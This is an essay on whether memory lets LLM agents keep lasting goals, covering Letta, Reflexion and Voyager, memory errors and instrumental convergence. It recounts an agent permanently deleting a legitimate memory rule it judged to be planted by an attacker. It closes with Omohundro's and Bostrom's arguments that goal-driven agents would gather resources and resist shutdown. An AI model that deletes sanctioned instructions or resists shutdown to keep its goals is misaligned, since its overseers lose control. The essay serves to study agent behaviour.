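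Letta's *Context Constitution*, a 2026 set of principles addressed to its agents, lists "persistent goals" among the contents of the system prompt and encourages agents to rewrite their own prompts. Letta hopes the agents will pursue "self-directed goals or tasks spanning years or even centuries", though it also asks them to aim for long-term helpfulness to their users. Letta bases its own prompts on these principles and trains models with them. If a Letta agent acted as though it had lasting goals of its own, it would therefore be at least partly following written guidance.

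Developers can still restrict what an agent edits. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* explains how to make a section of the prompt read-only, although sections are editable by default. In *How does memory work in Letta?*, a deployed agent lists well over a dozen sections of its memory. The section that holds its identity and purpose is read-only, and a person wrote it.

In June 2026 Letta tested whether models accept the role the principles describe. It gave them a persona, memories and a searchable history, then had another model press them for up to 20 turns to disown these. Nearly every model eventually described itself as temporary. Claude Opus 4.7, which resisted best overall, still said nothing of it would persist after the conversation. Instructions to reinforce a lasting identity helped at first, but their effect wore off as the pressure continued.

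Letta concludes that an agent which expects to disappear has no stake in keeping its commitments. The test doesn't establish this, because it scored what agents said and agreed to during a conversation, not whether they later resumed unfinished work. An agent could plausibly call itself temporary and still finish all its tasks.

A later Letta benchmark, Context-Bench V2, tests how well agents follow, retrieve, write and tidy their memories. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found a standing rule in its own persona, judged that it looked like an instruction planted by an attacker, and deleted it permanently. Letta counts this as a failure because the rule was legitimate. This run shows that a model can reject text stored in its memory, so a goal written there lasts only as long as the model accepts it.

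### Memory files and their measured benefits

Other developers have adopted files as memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory in which Claude can view, create, edit and delete files. When a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to check the directory for earlier progress before doing anything else, to record progress, and to "ASSUME INTERRUPTION". For software projects that take several sessions, the document recommends keeping a progress log and a checklist of features, which Claude reads at the start of each new session. A Claude agent that opens its notes and continues yesterday's work is therefore following Anthropic's instruction, and in a software project set up this way, it takes its goals from the checklist.

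In 2025, Anthropic tested the memory tool on an internal set of search tasks. Combining it with context editing, which clears old tool results from the context window, improved performance by 39%. Context editing alone improved performance by 29%, so adding memory raised it by only about another 8% (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08).

Other published figures mostly measure recall. In *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), Letta put the long invented conversations of a test called LoCoMo into an ordinary file and let an agent running on GPT-4o mini search it. The agent scored 74.0%, compared with 68.5% reported for the best version of Mem0, a specialised memory product. However, *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) reports 72.3% for the same model with the whole conversation in its prompt. The two results come from separate experiments, but they suggest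 that searching the file worked little better than reading the whole conversation. Letta points out that LoCoMo tests retrieval and not the wider management of memory. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) still used it in *MEMOS* to compare their more elaborate "memory operating system" with its rivals.

### Agents that schedule their own next run

Letta dropped MemGPT's continuation flag from its recommended design in October 2025 because developers now train models to continue through several steps on their own. Letta notes that an agent meant to wake up repeatedly now needs custom prompting to explain that it will do so.

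Schedules now wake the agents. In Letta's *Schedules*, every scheduled task has a written prompt, such as an instruction to prepare a morning briefing, and each run starts a new conversation by default. Agents can create these tasks if a user asks. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, examined the code of Letta's coding agent and found a "wake" function that saves a prompt for a later turn. The agent's instructions distinguish an intention that it only remembers from a reminder that will wake it. They also tell background runs to stop if their purpose no longer applies.

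An agent with these functions could run its own project. It could write an aim into its system prompt today and schedule a prompt to resume work on it tomorrow, without any human action in between. That doesn't mean agents do this unasked. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers ran agents on OpenClaw, which also offers memory, wake-ups and scheduled jobs. Most of the actions that looked autonomous still involved a person, who might restart a failed job or message an agent to check its email. After fixing problems in their setup, the researchers saw no autonomous behaviour that the operators had not explicitly requested.

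## Reflexion: written self-criticism kept between attempts

A MemGPT agent can store anything its model selects. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tried a much narrower memory, which holds only the agent's written criticism of its own failed attempts. After failing a task, the agent writes a note about what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. It keeps trying mostly because the harness starts each new attempt, though from outside this can look like the agent's own determination.

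### The loop

The system has three parts. The actor is a language model that attempts the task. The evaluator scores the attempt, often with nothing more than a pass or a fail. The self-reflection model, also a language model, turns a failure into advice. One round goes as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task, and the harness records its actions and their results. This record is the trajectory.
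2. The evaluator scores the trajectory. If it passes, the loop ends.
3. If it fails, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a short note on what the actor should have done.
4. The harness adds the note to memory and keeps only the latest one to three notes, so that they fit into the context window.
5. The harness resets the environment and gives the actor the same task again, with the notes in its prompt.

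The third step is the difficult one because the evaluator may report only that the attempt failed, and the model then has to work out which of perhaps thirty actions caused the failure.

In Luo and colleagues' formula, the instruction I is the same at every attempt and only the memory m differs. An online review of the project's code, also titled *Reflexion*, points out that a note written for one task is never carried over to another, and that a mistaken note stays in the prompt until newer notes push it out.

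### A mug and a desk lamp

One published example comes from ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. The agent is in a room with two desks, six drawers and six shelves, and its task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp.

In the first attempt, the agent plans to find a mug and then a lamp. It searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, which holds both. It picks up the mug and now only has to switch on the lamp, but it starts looking for one instead. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and the game returns "Nothing happens." It then walks to desk 2, which has no lamp, and decides that it has found one. It tries twice to switch it on, and the attempt fails.

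In the note, the agent writes that it searched in the wrong order and should have looked for the lamp first. It also writes that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it plans to go there. In the second attempt, the agent goes to desk 1, picks up the mug and turns on the lamp, which takes three actions.

The diagnosis was wrong, because the lamp had been next to the mug all along and the agent picked up the mug first in the second attempt too. The note still helped because it recorded where the lamp was, so a note can improve the next attempt even when its explanation of the last one is wrong.

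The agent returned to the mug because the harness reset the room and set the task again. In the code that Shinn and colleagues published, one setting fixes the number of attempts and another turns off the stored notes for comparison. The harness still resets the room and repeats the task with the notes off, so the two versions are equally persistent, and any difference between their scores is a competence gain. The agent also cannot choose its own task, unlike Voyager, a Minecraft agent whose developers used Reflexion as a baseline.

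### What the notes improved in 2023

Shinn and colleagues ran GPT-3 on 134 ALFWorld tasks. A simple rule ended an attempt when the agent kept repeating an action that got the same response, or took more than 30 actions. With notes, the agent completed 130 tasks over 12 consecutive attempts. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts when it had no notes. Retrying alone evidently solved the tasks that needed some luck, and the agent then kept making the same mistakes.

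Reflexion also tested agents on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In an ablation, the agent received the relevant text and the record of its last attempt, either with or without a written reflection. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, or about eight questions. This is modest evidence that written criticism helps more than the record alone.

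Results on other tests were mixed. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems, and StarChat-beta was a much weaker open model.

| Test | Model | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, relevant text supplied | GPT-4 | 68% | 80% |
| HumanEval, Python | GPT-4 | 80% | 91% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | GPT-4 | 60% | 68% |
| MBPP, Python | GPT-4 | 80% | 77% |
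| HumanEval, Python | StarChat-beta | 26% | 26% |

The method also failed on WebShop, a simulated online store. After four attempts at each of 100 shopping requests, the agent showed no sign of improving and its notes were unhelpful, so the researchers stopped the runs. They attribute the failure to the variety of searches the task requires.

The loss on MBPP shows that an evaluator's mistake can end the loop before the agent has reached the goal. For programming problems, the agent wrote its own tests, and the harness stopped once the code passed them. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed were incorrect, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

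On the Rust problems, an agent that had tests and wrote notes scored 68%, compared with 60% for a single attempt. Without the notes, it did no better than a single attempt. When it wrote notes but had no tests, it scored only 52%, because it couldn't tell when its code was right and kept editing it.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the evaluator also accounts for much of the gain on questions. Reflexion's harness compared each HotPotQA answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. With this check, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to revise an answer, its accuracy fell to 43% after two rounds. The sample was only 100 questions, but GPT-4 showed the same pattern on school mathematics, where its accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the correct answers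 as a guide and fell to 89.0% without them.

An example from Reflexion's appendix shows why. The agent was asked which of two musicians had belonged to more bands. It chose Pete Doherty, and the harness marked the answer incorrect. On the second attempt, the agent credited both men with seven bands but chose the other one. Because there were only two options, the agent could infer the right answer from being told that its first was incorrect.

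This concern still applies to newer models. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found that their reflections mostly confirmed the first answer. According to *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a model that revises its work without new information behaves much as if it were generating a fresh answer. Both results concern revision within a single problem, so they provide little evidence about storing notes, but they do suggest that a stored note will be only as good as the feedback it is based on.

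### Notes compared with full records

Luo and colleagues argue against keeping raw trajectories in place of written criticism, because trajectories inevitably contain hallucinations, faulty logic and wasted effort, which reflection can filter out. The best support for their view comes from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, in which Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to rewards, to train the small model Qwen3-4B to improve over three attempts at the same task. They then compared versions that carried different information from one attempt to the next. The figures are success rates within three attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes.

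| Carried to the next attempt | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Reflections alone did best each time, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused. But the model had to learn to write useful ones. Before training, it solved 12.1% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts with Reflexion-style prompting, and 12.9% with plain prompting.

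The training also comes closer than Reflexion does to an aim that extends beyond one episode. When the researchers calculated the reward for an action, they counted later attempts too, at 0.6 of their value for each attempt further on:

return = rest of this attempt + 0.6 × next attempt + 0.36 × the one after

A move that loses the current game can therefore be worth making if it reveals something useful for the next. The trained agent won 44.1% of Minesweeper games on the first attempt and 74.4% within three attempts, while the best conventionally trained agent won 52.0% and 55.1%. These results are consistent with an agent that gives up some success now for more later. However, the researchers built that trade-off into the reward, and the harness always returned the agent to the same game. Nobody gave it a different task in between to see whether it would return to the first.

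*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated writing a reflection from keeping it. During training, the model attempted a problem, reflected on the result and tried again. If the second attempt went well, the harness stored the reflection for use with later problems. The researchers tested two models on three kinds of task. In all six cases, replacing the reflection with the full first attempt and a general instruction to improve lowered the final score, for example from 0.87 to 0.59 for Qwen3-4B on Sokoban.

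Removing the stored reflections had much less effect. The score fell in three of the six cases, stayed the same in two, and rose from 0.20 to 0.24 for Olmo3-7B on Sokoban. Shi and colleagues suggest that inaccurate early reflections had carried over and made recovery harder. This one small rise could be chance, but on this evidence, writing a criticism helps more reliably than storing old ones.

Their method also trains the model to reproduce its successful second attempts without seeing the reflection. After this training, the lesson is in the weights, so searching the memory store wouldn't reveal it. A goal could in principle end up in the weights in the same way.

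### False diagnoses that stay in memory

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls "self-reinforcing error" the central risk of this kind of memory, and argues that the risk grows the longer an agent runs. An agent that wrongly concludes that some approach never works will avoid it, so it will never discover the mistake.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for such errors in the logs of a Reflexion agent that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agent had written at least one note in 50 ALFWorld tasks. In 16 of those, at least half of the notes after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. By the researchers' count, none of the 121 notes in these 16 tasks mentioned the right object. In the most striking case, the task was to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the harness had shown the agent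 the correct task at every reset.

If that is what happened, a stored error overrode a plain instruction 14 times, but there are reasons to doubt it. The researchers identified the correct objects from the game file names, so a mismatch between files and logs would produce the same zero. They also list how many attempts each of the 16 tasks took in the original runs, and 12 took fewer than ten. An agent looking for the wrong object would be unlikely to succeed so often. Elsewhere they state that none of the 16 were solved within ten attempts, which contradicts their table.

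A second experiment avoids the labelling problem. Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the memory before every attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, where it had needed seven and eight attempts with notes, so the notes had probably held it back on those two. It still failed the other 14 after ten attempts without notes, so memory can't have been the only obstacle on those tasks. The researchers acknowledge that two tasks are a small basis for a causal claim.

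They then tried GPT-4o mini with notes. It named the right object in every note but solved only two of the 16. An agent can have an accurate record of its goal and still lack the skill to reach it.

The logs also contain a less dramatic but more believable error. On one programming problem, the agent wrote in nine notes that its code did not update the upper and lower bounds of a search, but it never identified the input that made the program run forever. To address such errors, Dixit and colleagues have an ordinary program extract the exact action or test that failed and put it in the reflection prompt. In the household tasks, this sharply reduced the repetition and let the agent solve three of the 16.

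### Errors that outlast the note

Reflexion's notes serve one task and soon drop out of the prompt. A bad lesson can do more harm when an agent keeps it for other tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, October 2026) describes "error reproduction", in which an error can survive even after someone deletes it.

Suppose the choir's agent stores the rule that members without an email address have left. It sends them nothing for weeks, and the harness saves the records. The secretary then notices the rule and deletes it. Later the model reviews the old records, finds no replies from these members, infers that they have left, and writes the rule again, now with apparent evidence for it.

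To see which kind of memory works best, Wang and colleagues had three open models practise on three sets of tasks, ALFWorld, WebShop and the science simulation ScienceWorld. After ten rounds of practice they froze the memory and tested the agents on new tasks. These are the averages over all nine combinations:

| Kept from earlier tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
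| Trajectories, rules and summaries | 49.3% |
| Reflexion's notes | 52.9% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with advice written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory beat having none. The best design kept records of what happened, wrote advice from them when a task called for it, and discarded the advice afterwards. When the researchers changed this design to store its advice, Llama-4-Scout's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, about what it achieved with no memory. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next's rate fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

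These averages seem to conflict with the Sokoban result, where reflections easily beat trajectories, but two differences between the settings could explain this. Jiang and colleagues trained their model to write good reflections, and it used each one on the puzzle that had prompted it, whereas Wang and colleagues used models without this training and applied the lessons to different tasks. A lesson that records a lamp on desk 1, for example, is very useful in that room but misleading in a room where the lamp is somewhere else.

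The evidence that errors in old rules lead to errors in new ones is weaker than the evidence that stored advice can hurt. Wang and colleagues recorded which old rules had been in the prompt when the agent produced each trajectory, and traced new rules back to them. In most of the six settings they examined, rules traced back to a suspect rule were more often suspect than other rules, by as much as 55 percentage points. But a rule counted as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where it came up, so a sound rule that came up on hard tasks would look suspect too. The researchers present this as an association and do not claim a cause.

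They also ran a small controlled test with 30 tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 40% with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The difference between wrong rules and none is about one task, so the test is much stronger evidence that correct rules help than that wrong rules hurt.

### Repeating a strategy and keeping a goal

Repeating a failed strategy is poor evidence of a persistent goal, because pursuing a goal persistently includes changing methods that fail. In the programming example, the agent made the same mistake nine times. The harness supplied the goal again at every attempt, while memory preserved the agent's belief about what to fix, namely the bounds.

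The tomato case, if it was real, is harder to classify. The notes replaced the goal of the task, but the agent might still have been trying to do what the user asked, with a false belief about what that was. An observer would see goal drift whether the agent had a false belief or a new goal. The difference would matter for fixing it, because a mistaken agent should change course once it accepts the correct instruction, whereas an agent with a new goal might not.

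The room with the desk lamp suggests a way to tell means from ends. Suppose the agent has a stored note that the lamp is on desk 1. Before the next episode, the researchers move the lamp to a shelf and make sure the agent sees it there. Some agents get the old task again, to examine the mug with the lamp. Others get a new one, to put a pencil in a drawer. What the agent does depends on what its memory has preserved:

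| What memory has preserved | With the old task | With the new task |
|---|---|---|
| A routine that the agent copies | Goes to desk 1 | Goes to desk 1 |
| A belief about where the lamp is | Takes the mug to the shelf | Puts the pencil away and stops |
| A goal of examining the mug | Takes the mug to the shelf | Also takes the mug to the shelf, before or after the pencil |

An agent that held a belief very firmly might still go to desk 1 under the old task, but the belief would give it no reason to go there for a pencil. So only the new task, like the choir secretary's newsletter, can show whether the agent has a lasting goal.

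The experiment also needs to control the wording of the note. Reflexion's note about the lamp repeated the task, and a model could easily treat such a sentence as a current instruction. The researchers could give half the agents a note with only the lamp's location, and the other half a note that also states the old aim and marks it as belonging to an earlier task. If agents return to the mug only with the second note, the stored sentence carries the goal from one episode to the next.

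Shinn and colleagues couldn't have seen this difference, because they always gave the agent the same task again. Wang and colleagues changed the task but scored only whether the agent completed the new one. Their records of failed attempts might show whether any agent was still working on something from an earlier task.

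## Voyager: self-proposed tasks and a growing skill library

Reflexion's harness gave the agent the same task again after every failure. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the model choose its next task. The agent, Voyager, plays Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and turn them into tools and buildings. Voyager keeps two kinds of memory between tasks: lists of the tasks it has completed and failed, and a skill library of working programs that it can retrieve and combine.

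There is good evidence that the skill library made the agent more capable. It is less clear whether Voyager also had goals of its own, because the researchers wrote its overall aim into the prompt and let the model choose only the individual tasks.

### One task, from proposal to storage

Each cycle starts with what Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. The harness prompts GPT-4 to act as a mentor and choose the next task. The prompt describes the agent's state, including its inventory, its health, and nearby blocks and creatures, and lists its completed and failed tasks. GPT-4 reasons about the agent's progress, then outputs a single task in a short fixed form, such as mining three blocks or crafting one item.

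The harness then prompts GPT-4 to write a program for the task using Mineflayer, a set of commands for controlling Minecraft characters. The prompt includes five programs from the skill library. To choose them, the harness has GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, write a general suggestion for how to do the task, then picks the stored programs whose descriptions are most similar to that suggestion and to recent feedback from the game. In a check of 309 retrievals, the five included the right program 96.5% of the time.

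Next, the harness runs the new program and collects any error messages and reports from the game, for example that the agent needs two more planks. In a separate call, GPT-4 judges from the agent's state whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests a correction. GPT-4 gets up to four rounds to produce a program that passes. If one passes, GPT-3.5 writes a description of it, and the harness stores the program and adds the task to the completed list. If none passes, the harness lists the task as failed and the curriculum proposes another. Voyager therefore gives up on a task after a fixed number of rounds, regardless of whether the model would predict success with more.

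### From a log to an iron pickaxe

In Minecraft, a player can gather wood by hand but needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore and a furnace to smelt the ore. The curriculum prompt contains a worked example of the first step, in which the agent has nothing and its next task is to get a log.

Later programs build on earlier ones. A stored program for making planks checks whether the agent has a log and, if not, calls the program for mining one. The agent turns planks into sticks and a wooden pickaxe, then uses the pickaxe to mine stone for a better pickaxe and a furnace. A program for smelting five pieces of raw iron makes a furnace if the agent has none, finds a free spot for it and uses coal to smelt the iron into ingots. The agent makes an iron pickaxe from three of the ingots and two sticks, and another stored program equips that pickaxe to mine rock deep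 underground.

A program can pass its check and still be faulty. If the agent has no log, the planks program mines one but doesn't recheck the inventory, so it can't determine which kind of planks to make and fails. It probably passed because the agent was already carrying logs. GPT-4 could repair the mistake once it caused an error, but until then the faulty program stayed in the library, just as a wrong diagnosis can stay in Reflexion's notes.

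One of the published programs catches five fish. If something cancels a cast, it tries again, and it stops only when it has all five. The agent persists through interruptions because the code contains an ordinary loop. The program runs only when GPT-4 uses it for a task, and it gives the agent no reason to keep fishing after the fifth fish.

### Who supplied the goals

Voyager's goals exist at several levels, and they come from different places.

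| Level | Example | Who supplied it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | "discover as many diverse things as possible" | The researchers, in the prompt | The whole run |
| Rules for choosing tasks | Look for rare resources; don't build | The researchers, in the prompt | The whole run |
| Task | Smelt five pieces of raw iron | GPT-4 | At most four rounds |
| Step within a task | Make a furnace first | GPT-4, often through a stored program | Until the program ends |

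The overall aim lasts because the harness puts it into the prompt each time GPT-4 chooses a task. The same prompt describes a player who wants to "become the best Minecraft player in the world" and should upgrade its equipment. It rules out building, planting and trading, mostly because GPT-4 couldn't see the screen to check the results. The harness also controls the information GPT-4 receives when choosing. For the first seven tasks, the prompt lists only basic inventory items, such as wood, coal and simple tools, so that the agent learns elementary skills first.

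There is still a reasonable case for calling the agent's choice of tasks self-direction. Nobody told it to smelt iron, and Wang and colleagues describe its goals as "self-driven". They wanted the tasks to fit the surroundings, so that an agent in a desert would gather sand and cactus before looking for iron. In the run that crossed a desert, the agent did collect sand and cactus. Researchers call agents that generate their own goals "autotelic", and *MAGELLAN* (2025) applies the word to agents that work out their own learning curriculum. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, point out that an agent's code or system prompt always constrains the goals it can set. If a supplied aim ruled out self-direction, no agent could qualify, and neither could a salesperson who is told to find new customers and decides whom to call.

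The case against is that the aim Voyager was given and the model's training left little to decide. As *Lomekwi* (2026) notes, GPT-4 had basic knowledge of Minecraft before it played, so it could know which tools lead to which materials. All three of Voyager's main runs, in very different terrain, produced a full suit of iron armour, a shield and an iron sword. This is roughly what one would expect from any well-informed player told to upgrade its equipment. Training seems to have similarly influenced Nachkov and colleagues' agent, which ran on the small model Qwen3-4B and was told to propose its own tasks. Left to itself, it wrote a calculator, a password generator and several number checkers, all common programming exercises.

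The tasks also changed when researchers changed the prompt. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) rebuilt Voyager on GPT-4o, a newer model that can read screenshots. With the prompts almost unchanged, the agent crafted successively better pickaxes, as before. When the researchers replaced the rules against building with encouragement to build, the agent began to set itself building tasks and completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 iterations.

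Voyager chose its own tasks, but only as means to an aim that someone else had written in its prompt. It was self-directed in that limited sense, but it did not have a self-directed project, meaning one whose aim appears in no prompt. The harness also had nowhere to store such an aim. It saved the name of each task but not GPT-4's reasons for choosing it, and the prompt asked for only one task at a time. If GPT-4 had chosen to mine iron in order to build a railway, that plan would have been lost by the next choice, unless GPT-4 thought of it again on seeing the iron in the inventory.

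Failed tasks are a possible exception. They stay on a list, and the curriculum can propose them again later, when the agent is better equipped. Returning to a failed task might be evidence of a goal that outlasted an interruption. But the prompt labels these tasks as too hard, and the researchers measured items, tools and distance travelled, not how often the agent returned to abandoned tasks.

### What the curriculum and the library contributed

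Wang and colleagues gave each agent three runs of 160 iterations, where an iteration is roughly one round of writing and running a program. Voyager collected 63 different items on average. AutoGPT, a program in which GPT-4 splits a goal into subgoals, collected 11, 22 and 25 in its three runs. Reflexion collected five in every run. These agents had nearly the same aim as Voyager, to explore the world and get as many items as possible, so Voyager's lead means it was better at the task.

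The choice of tasks strongly affected how many items the agent collected. When the researchers replaced the curriculum with tasks picked at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, the agent collected 93% fewer distinct items, which would leave about four. Random choice did badly because many tasks are impossible without the right tools. A hand-written sequence of ten tasks also did worse than GPT-4's choices, but the comparison was hardly fair, because the sequence led towards a diamond while the score counted distinct items. Without the GPT-4 call that judged whether a task had succeeded, the agent collected 73% fewer items.

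The library made little difference at first. The table gives the average number of iterations before the agent first made a tool from each material.

| Tool | With the skill library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 (3 of 3 runs) | 7 (3 of 3) |
| Stone | 11 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) |
| Iron | 21 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) |
| Diamond | 102 (1 of 3) | None in 160 iterations |

Each agent had only three runs, and the results varied a lot between them, so the difference for iron could be chance, and one diamond tool against none is weak evidence. The library's effect is clearer later in the runs, when the agent without it found few new items. This makes sense because advanced tasks have more steps that a stored program can handle.

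The agent without the library kept trying to discover new things, though less successfully, and this matters more for the question of goals. It suggests that the library helped the agent carry out tasks but was not where the goal was stored. None of the ablations removed the lists of completed and failed tasks, even though these are the part of Voyager's memory that shapes what it tries next. Nachkov and colleagues' agent suggests what might happen without them. It had to record its finished tasks in a file, and when it forgot, it often proposed the same task again in the next run, so an agent can look single-minded because its memory is poor.

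Removing the whole library also can't show what any one skill contributes. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, ran a more selective test with agents that had spent 30 hours on a simulated island and kept notes. They edited one agent's notes to remove every mention of a trick for making extra building blocks, then told the agent to build as many five-block towers as it could in an hour. Its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other assigned tasks did not change significantly, so this piece of memory corresponded closely to a particular ability.

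### The library in another agent's hands

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the skills would transfer. They put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not done before, with a limit of 50 iterations. They ran AutoGPT on the same tasks, with and without Voyager's skill library. GPT-4 split each task into subgoals for both agents, so neither used Voyager's curriculum, with its aim of discovering things. The table shows successful runs out of three, with the average number of iterations in brackets.

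| Assigned task | AutoGPT | AutoGPT with the library | Voyager without the library | Voyager with the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 0 | 1 (39) | 2 (36) | 3 (19) |
| Golden sword | 0 | 1 (30) | 3 (30) | 3 (18) |
| Bucket of lava | 0 | 0 | 3 (27) | 3 (21) |
| Compass | 0 | 2 (30) | 3 (26) | 3 (18) |

AutoGPT succeeded in four of twelve runs with the library and in none of twelve without it. Voyager succeeded in almost every run either way, but took about a third fewer iterations with the library. The stored programs were probably useful for all four tasks because each requires iron, either in the item itself or in the pickaxe needed to mine the material. Programs written during exploration were therefore useful for goals unrelated to exploration.

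AutoGPT with the skill library still did much worse than Voyager without it. One likely reason is that AutoGPT marked a subgoal complete whenever its program ran without an error, while Voyager had GPT-4 check the result. The rest of the harness seems to have mattered more than the stored skills in whether an agent finished its task.

The transfer test is good evidence that skills can move from one agent to another without the goal they were learned under, but it couldn't have detected a goal moving with them. The agents saw the stored programs only when they were writing code for a subgoal, so they had no occasion to treat them as suggestions for what to do. In a better test, researchers could give the lists of completed and failed tasks to an agent with a different aim and see whether it attempted the failed tasks.

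### Self-set tasks and Minecraft agents since 2023

A newer model did not automatically improve Voyager. Smyth and Suglia's version, which used GPT-4o and nearly unchanged prompts, made an iron pickaxe within 30 iterations in two of three runs, whereas the original succeeded in all three. They suggest the prompts suited the older model better.

Skill libraries are now used beyond Minecraft. According to *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), Anthropic's format for storing skills as folders of files has become an open standard, so developers can move skills between agents, as in the transfer test. In benchmarks, the effect of these skills on performance varies widely.

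Some newer agents also use stored skills to decide what to do next. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) keeps its skills in a tree sorted by category. When it has no tasks waiting, it scores possible new ones by a weighted sum of breadth, depth, usefulness and novelty. The harness calculates breadth and depth from the tree, and the model estimates the other two. Memory therefore directly influences what this agent pursues. But the designers chose the four criteria, which guide the agent much as the aim in Voyager's prompt does.

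In Minecraft, the agents of Project Sid set their own subgoals, but several other systems since Voyager have returned to assigned tasks while still storing skills. The agent in *MineEvolve* (2026) stores "remedies" for failures alongside skills, and rejects entries too vague to act on, such as advice to be more careful. With GPT-5.5 as its planner, it completed 77% of easier tasks, such as making stone tools, and 40% of harder ones, such as obtaining diamond equipment.

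*MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that models still had difficulty working out intermediate steps. The researchers removed tasks that depended mainly on special knowledge of Minecraft and combined others so that the agent had to discover unstated prerequisites. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 78% of single-step tasks but only 24% of multi-step tasks. The models were usually better at recognising their surroundings than at deciding what to do next. These results suggest that GPT-4's knowledge of the game accounted for much of Voyager's skill in choosing tasks.

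By October 2026, agents could finish the game without a curriculum or skill library designed for it. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents into a new world and told them only to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents used Mineflayer, as Voyager had, and shared a memory. They divided the work themselves and wrote 2,783 programs. They had iron tools after 14 minutes and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

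The Gemini agents also died 605 times. They recovered one another's lost items, whereas Voyager's harness revived it nearby with all its belongings after a death. The agents first reached the dragon's territory after about 13 and a half hours, then needed another 13 hours, nearly half the run, to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon. Voyager's harness would have listed a task as failed after four rounds.

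This is much stronger evidence than Voyager's runs that agents can keep working towards a distant goal and change their methods along the way. But Faldor and colleagues supplied that goal, and no other task competed with it. They report one successful run, with the shared memory in place throughout, so the run doesn't show how much of the agents' persistence depended on that memory.

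## Stored skills, knowledge and credentials as resources for later goals

Voyager's skill library helped with tasks unrelated to exploration, even when AutoGPT used it, so any agent with long-term plans would have a reason to want one like it. Instrumental convergence is the more general argument, well known in AI safety, that capable agents with almost any lasting goal will tend to gather and protect things that could be useful later. Even if it is right, detecting a lasting goal by watching what an agent collects is difficult in practice, because agents also collect things when their harness, designers or users make them do so.

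### From a lasting goal to a growing store

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't play chess when off, and it would try to steal resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states the general thesis in *The superintelligent will* (2012), which argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals.

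Applied to memory, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent has a goal that extends beyond its present task.
2. Some resources help with almost any goal.
3. A memory store lets the agent keep such resources, so they add up from one episode to the next.
4. The benefit the agent can expect later is greater than the cost of gathering and keeping them.
5. The agent can work this out and act on it.

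If all five hold, the agent has a reason to gather these resources and guard them, although other reasons may outweigh it.

Some resources are almost certainly useful for many different goals. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, includes information among them, and also describes efficiency improvements, which a system makes once and benefits from for as long as it runs. A stored skill fits the description of an efficiency improvement well. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney counts resources and information as forms of power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to examine agents whose desires are chosen at random, and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. Keeping a tested program seems to be such a choice, though a bias is much weaker than a drive to collect everything.

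Whether gathering is worthwhile depends on the future. In the simplest case, it pays when

expected later uses × saving per use > cost now

Suppose the choir's agent could spend 20 minutes writing a script that saves 4 minutes each time it checks the addresses. The script breaks even after five later uses, which takes five months if the agent checks the addresses monthly. If the secretary plans to close the list next week, the work is wasted. An agent whose only goal is to complete today's request gains nothing from later savings, so it has no reason of its own to write the script.

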